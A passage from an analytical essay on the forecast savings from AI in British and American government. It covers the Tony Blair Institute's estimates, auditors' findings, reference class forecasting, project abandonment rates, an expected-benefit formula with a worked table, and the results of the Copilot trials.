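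The first step used ChatGPT to judge which tasks in an American database of occupations AI could do. PC Gamer's *AI predicts that AI job automation is beneficial* reports experts' objection that AI can't reliably judge its own usefulness. The Tony Blair Institute defended the method as a kind of "wisdom of the crowd" and compared some results with an experiment on real workers. It had estimated time savings of 24.7 percent for management analysts and 19.5 percent for project managers, close to what the experiment found. This gives some support to the estimates of time saved, but such an experiment can't show whether an employer will still be using the tool three years later.

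The institute also tested how its result changed with the cost and speed of the rollout, and found it only "somewhat sensitive" to either. Its costs have headings for data systems, AI specialists, technology, training and redundancy payments, but none for abandoned projects.

The earlier paper, the Tony Blair Institute's *Governing in the Age of AI* (2024), was written with Faculty, a British AI company. It forecasts savings of £40 billion a year after costs, or £200 billion over five years, which assumes the full saving every year. Two months later the institute expected a cumulative net saving of only £15 billion after five years, because public bodies would need time to introduce the technology. Unless the two papers cover different five-year periods, allowing for the rollout removes more than 90 percent of the £200 billion, even if no system is abandoned. ITPro's *Tony Blair thinks AI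 is a silver bullet for public sector efficiency* gives the institute's timetable as up to £10 billion a year by the end of the current parliament and £34 billion by the end of the next.

*Governing in the Age of AI* recommends that auditors judge value for money in a way that makes departments more tolerant of failure. It also proposes a fund for councils that would back a portfolio of AI projects, pool the risk and give more money to those that succeed. But its summary deducts only upfront and ongoing costs from the forecast benefits, and doesn't estimate how many projects would fail.

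The paper forecast that AI would help the welfare department, DWP, clear its backlog of claims for the personal independence payment within ten months, at an extra processing cost of less than £100,000. That is about 10 pence of computing per claim, which excludes the cost of making such a tool reliable and expanding it. Eight months later, DWP had dropped Aigent, which was meant to speed up decisions on the same benefit by a different method.

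The institute's paper also forecast that AI would cut the cost of public consultations by 80 percent and save £65 million a year, assuming government runs 700 to 800 of them. Consult, the government's own tool, saved about £20,000 per consultation in tests. Across 750 consultations, that would come to £15 million, or 23 percent of the forecast. The test cases may not have been typical, and the forecast may have included work other than analysing the answers. Still, Consult appears to fall well short of the forecast, and it is one of the more successful tools.

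The institute later estimated that AI could save councils in England and Wales up to £8 billion a year. According to UKAuthority's *Tony Blair Institute bangs drum for AI in local government*, it based this estimate on a mapping of one council's tasks, at least 26 percent of which AI could automate or improve.

### What auditors and committees found

Governments have made forecasts like these before. The Government Digital Service's *The Digital Efficiency Report* (2012) forecast that putting government services online would save £1.7 to £1.8 billion of the £6 to £9 billion spent on them each year. The National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2023) found that departments still relied on old systems for critical work, including the records behind £104 billion a year in state pensions. It warned that new software doesn't lower running costs much unless departments also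 modernise those systems and the way they work. The Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about AI.

Promised savings are hard to verify. Computer Weekly reported in 2023, citing an earlier Public Accounts Committee report, that government services rarely have a single owner or up-to-date figures on cost and performance. In December 2025, the committee found that departments have neither a duty nor an incentive to collect detailed cost data, according to Beyond The Vote (2025), a website that summarises parliamentary documents. A department can't know how much an AI tool has saved if it doesn't know what the service cost before it bought the tool.

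Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs the committee, pressed the government on this in a March 2026 letter, the House of Commons' *AI efficiencies* (2026). He asked how officials had calculated a "curiously specific" saving of 26 minutes per person per day, how saved minutes would turn into benefits, and whether those benefits would exceed the cost of licences, training, maintenance and security. He noted that only 5.5 percent of civil servants had digital expertise in April 2025, compared with a target of 10 percent.

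Beyond The Vote's *Rewiring the state* (2026) reports that in June 2026 another committee, for science, innovation and technology, listed "hype" among four barriers to digital government and gave the £45 billion claim as the example, calling it unsupported.

American agencies also mostly report the benefits they expect. GAO counted 282 uses of generative AI at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 32 in 2023. Of the 282, 159 were still proposals or in development, so the benefits in their inventory entries could only be predictions.

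### Forecasting from past projects

*Reference class forecasting* starts from the results of similar past projects instead of the plan for the new one. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the idea in the 1970s, after observing that people who plan a project think about its details and forget how such projects usually go. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, later turned it into a practical method. A forecaster chooses a group of comparable past projects (the *reference class*), finds out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. The forecast should be close to the middle of the distribution unless there is good evidence that the new project differs from the others.

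Most experience with the method comes from forecasting the cost of roads and railways. Public IT costs are harder to forecast because the worst overruns are so extreme. In 2011, Flyvbjerg and his colleague Alexander Budzier examined 1,471 IT projects, mostly in the public sector. The average project cost 27 percent more than planned, but one in six went over budget by 200 percent on average. Those projects account for the whole overrun, which implies that the rest came in slightly under budget on average. Adding 27 percent to every budget would therefore be too much for most projects and far too little for the ones that go badly wrong. The British Treasury's guidance on optimism in business cases allows for this with a wide range of adjustments, adding up to 200 percent to the capital cost of equipment and development projects, which include software.

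This research covers costs and delays much more than benefits, and there is little evidence of how much the method has improved forecasts for public IT. The US federal inventory provides a reference class for how long government AI projects last, but there is no comparable record of how much benefit they delivered.

The forecaster also has to decide how narrow the reference class should be. A county that plans a child-welfare score could use the three well-documented tools in Illinois, Oregon and Allegheny County, but three cases are too few to give a useful distribution. The 2024 federal inventory is large enough, with 2,133 entries, although it includes research projects and transcription software that have little in common with scoring families. A sensible compromise is to start with the abandonment rate for the large class and adjust it for the stage the project has reached. For a tool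 already in daily use, 10 percent a year is a better starting point than 15 percent.

### Failure rates from business

People cite several much higher figures for AI in companies. It is worth checking what each one measures before using it in a forecast for government.

People who claim that more than 80 percent of AI projects fail usually cite a 2024 RAND study. RAND took that figure from other people's estimates, which it cited in its introduction, and did not measure the rate itself. Its own research consisted of interviews with 65 data scientists and engineers about why projects fail.

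The 95 percent figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It is the share of organisations that had seen no measurable return from generative AI, and is based on 52 interviews, 153 survey responses and a review of some 300 public projects. Sixty percent of organisations had investigated a tool built for a particular task, 20 percent had piloted one and 5 percent had put one into successful use. About one in four organisations that ran a pilot therefore succeeded, and the other 95 percent includes many that never ran a pilot. Forty percent had put a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT into use.

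Gartner, a research and advisory firm, predicted in 2024 that by the end of 2025 companies would abandon at least 30 percent of generative AI projects after a proof of concept. In 2025 it predicted that they would cancel more than 40 percent of AI agent projects by the end of 2027. Both are forecasts, so using them as evidence for another forecast would be circular.

None of these figures is an annual rate, so they are easy to misread next to the federal 15 percent. If 15 percent of the remaining systems stop each year, about 80 percent will have stopped after ten years. That matches the figure RAND cited, but some of those systems would have done useful work for nine years and would not count as failures.

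### The expected benefit of one system

For a single system, the effect of abandonment can be written as a formula:

E = Σ B × s × (1 − a)^(t − 1) − C − X − H

The sum runs over the years *t* of the system's planned life. *B* is the promised annual benefit after running costs, *s* is the share of that benefit the system delivers, and *a* is the annual abandonment rate. If systems are abandoned only at the end of a year, (1 − a)^(t − 1) is the chance that the system is still in use in year *t*. *C* is the cost of building the system and *X* the cost of shutting it down. *H* is the expected compensation, which is the amount the government would have to pay if the system harmed people, multiplied by the chance of that harm.

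Suppose a department builds a tool that sorts grant applications. The business case has a forecast benefit of £10 million a year for ten years. The tool costs £15 million to build and £2 million to shut down. There is a 2 percent chance of a mistake that costs £50 million in compensation, so *H* is £1 million. The table shows the expected net benefit over ten years, in millions of pounds.

| Annual abandonment rate | All of the promised benefit | Half of it | A quarter of it |
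|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.0 | 32.0 | 7.0 |
| 5% | 62.3 | 22.1 | 2.1 |
| 15% | 35.5 | 8.8 | −4.6 |
| 30% | 14.4 | −1.8 | −9.9 |

The business case comes to £82 million with no abandonment and the full benefit. With a 15 percent abandonment rate and half of the benefit, it falls to £8.8 million.

With that £8.8 million as the baseline, raising the abandonment rate from 5 to 30 percent lowers the result by about £24 million, while raising the share of the benefit delivered from a quarter to all of it raises the result by £40 million. Halving the delivered share lowers the result as much as raising the abandonment rate from 15 to 37 percent. The share can plausibly vary that much. In *How much time and money can AI save government*, an older forecast, Deloitte expected AI to free 30 percent of government staff time with adequate investment but only 2 to 4 percent with minimal investment.

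Building costs matter less in an ordinary case. A 27 percent overrun would cost the department about £4 million, although a 200 percent overrun would cost £30 million and wipe out the benefit. Compensation is a small item for a tool that sorts grant applications, but it can outweigh everything else for a system that takes money from people. At a 2 percent chance of paying compensation, raising the possible bill from £50 million to £1 billion would add £19 million to the expected cost. Robodebt's two settlements came to about 660 million Australian dollars, on top of the refunds.

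The formula probably slightly overstates the loss from abandonment. It leaves out agencies' tendency to stop their weaker tools first, which makes the lost benefit smaller than the number of abandoned tools suggests. The example also leaves out discounting, the practice of giving less weight to later years. Discounting would reduce all the benefits and make abandonment matter slightly less, since most of the benefits lost to abandonment would have come in those later years.

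### From one system to a national total

A national estimate such as the £45 billion covers thousands of tools, so the benefit depends heavily on whether departments replace the ones they abandon. If they abandon 15 percent a year and never replace any, only 44 percent are still running after five years. If they replace each one after a gap of a year, the average tool runs for about 6.7 years before that gap. Roughly 87 percent of the tasks would then have a working tool at any time, and the £45 billion would fall to about £39 billion, before subtracting the cost of rebuilding each tool every seven or eight years.

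Multiplying the £45 billion by the five-year survival rate would therefore be a mistake unless departments go back to working by hand. Some do, as Amsterdam's welfare office did after it dropped Smart Check. But Redbox's users moved to commercial assistants and may still save as much time. The federal inventory doesn't record which retired uses were replaced, so the right reduction for abandonment could be close to zero or well over half.

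### What office assistants save

Estimating the delivered share requires evidence from real use. The largest British trial tested Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into ordinary office software. About 20,000 civil servants used it for three months in late 2024, and Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* reports that they saved an average of 26 minutes each per day. In a separate trial of coding assistants, government engineers reported saving 56 minutes.

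Twenty-six minutes is about 6 percent of a 7-hour-24-minute working day, while the Tony Blair Institute's estimate of a fifth of staff time would be nearly 90 minutes. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the institute considered every kind of AI, including robots and sensors, but it suggests how far a general office assistant falls short of the forecast. The saving could still be worthwhile. At the median civil service salary of £33,980, 6 percent of a year's work is worth about £2,000, and a Copilot licence costs roughly £300 a year at list price.

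But the 26 minutes are the users' own estimates, and people are not good at judging how long a task would have taken without help. They may also forget the time they spent checking or correcting the assistant's work.

The Department for Business and Trade evaluated the same product more thoroughly over the same three months. It gave out 1,000 licences, mostly to volunteers, and about 300 users agreed to let researchers analyse their data. The researchers used diaries, interviews and timed tasks, which they also gave to people without Copilot. Copilot users wrote and summarised text faster. They made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse. They were slower and less accurate at spreadsheet analysis than people without Copilot. City AM's *MPs urge Whitehall to prioritise AI training as digital gap widens* reports that the department found Copilot saved time but found no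 measurable gain in productivity.

The department's usage records also make large time savings look doubtful. Users averaged 72 actions with Copilot in 63 working days, or slightly more than one a day. To save 26 minutes a day at that rate, each action would have to save about 23 minutes. Summarising a long report might save that much time, but rewording an email wouldn't.

This evaluation could have missed a productivity gain, because its timed comparison was small, three months is a short time to learn a new tool, and the department had no good measure of output. Microsoft and its competitors have also improved their assistants a great deal since 2024. Together, the two trials suggest that office assistants save some time on some tasks, but neither shows how much of that time departments turned into better or cheaper services, which was Clifton-Brown's question.

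### Whether the past rate will hold

There are good reasons to expect future projects to do better than past ones. Both the British trials and the Tony Blair Institute's estimates relied on the models of 2024, and those of late 2026 are far more capable. A prototype that DWP couldn't make reliable in 2024 might work today. Building software is also getting faster. In a 2026 pilot at the environment department, AI did nine months of coding work in four weeks, according to Beyond The Vote's *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026).

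A department can tolerate frequent abandonment if each tool costs little and is easy to replace. If the grant tool cost £3 million instead of £15 million, it would have an expected benefit of about £10 million even with a 30 percent abandonment rate and half the promised benefit.

Many of these programs ended for reasons that a better model would not have fixed. A better model would not have given Robodebt a legal basis or let an independent body inspect SyRI. Chicago's list ended when a grant ran out, and New York's MyCity chatbot lasted until the city had a new mayor. Officials at 10 of the 12 agencies that GAO questioned said that existing federal policies, such as privacy rules, could be an obstacle to generative AI. Technologists who had successfully expanded a pilot told Brookings that they had depended heavily on a supervisor who let them experiment. Beyond The Vote's *Letter from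 the Permanent Secretary* (2026) says that the British government has delayed some of the reforms to old systems and procurement that its AI plans depend on.

Older technology alone doesn't explain the 15 percent rate, since about a quarter of the 2024 entries at the agencies GAO studied already used generative AI. Faster progress could even raise the rate, because agencies would replace systems sooner, though the public would lose less each time.

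A single abandonment rate doesn't suit every system. An office assistant or a summarising tool may well have a shorter life than the federal average, and a forecast can allow for that with a small deduction for switching. For a system that decides on benefits or flags people for investigation, the old rate is still the best guide. Better models may reduce its errors, but the legal and organisational risks remain, as does the possibility of a large compensation bill.

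### When stopping raises the total

A low abandonment rate is not a good target in itself. Suppose a department has ideas for ten tools, each equally likely to bring a net gain of £20 million or a loss of £10 million in full use. Introducing all ten without testing has an expected value of £50 million. If the department first pilots each one for £1 million and stops those that would lose money, it can expect to keep five tools worth £100 million and spend £10 million on pilots, for a net gain of £90 million. That is £40 million more than it would expect without pilots, even though it abandons half of its projects.

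The gain depends on staff using the pilots to tell good tools from bad ones. If they ran all ten without properly judging the results, the department would approve every tool and end up with £40 million, which is £10 million less than if it had never tested them.
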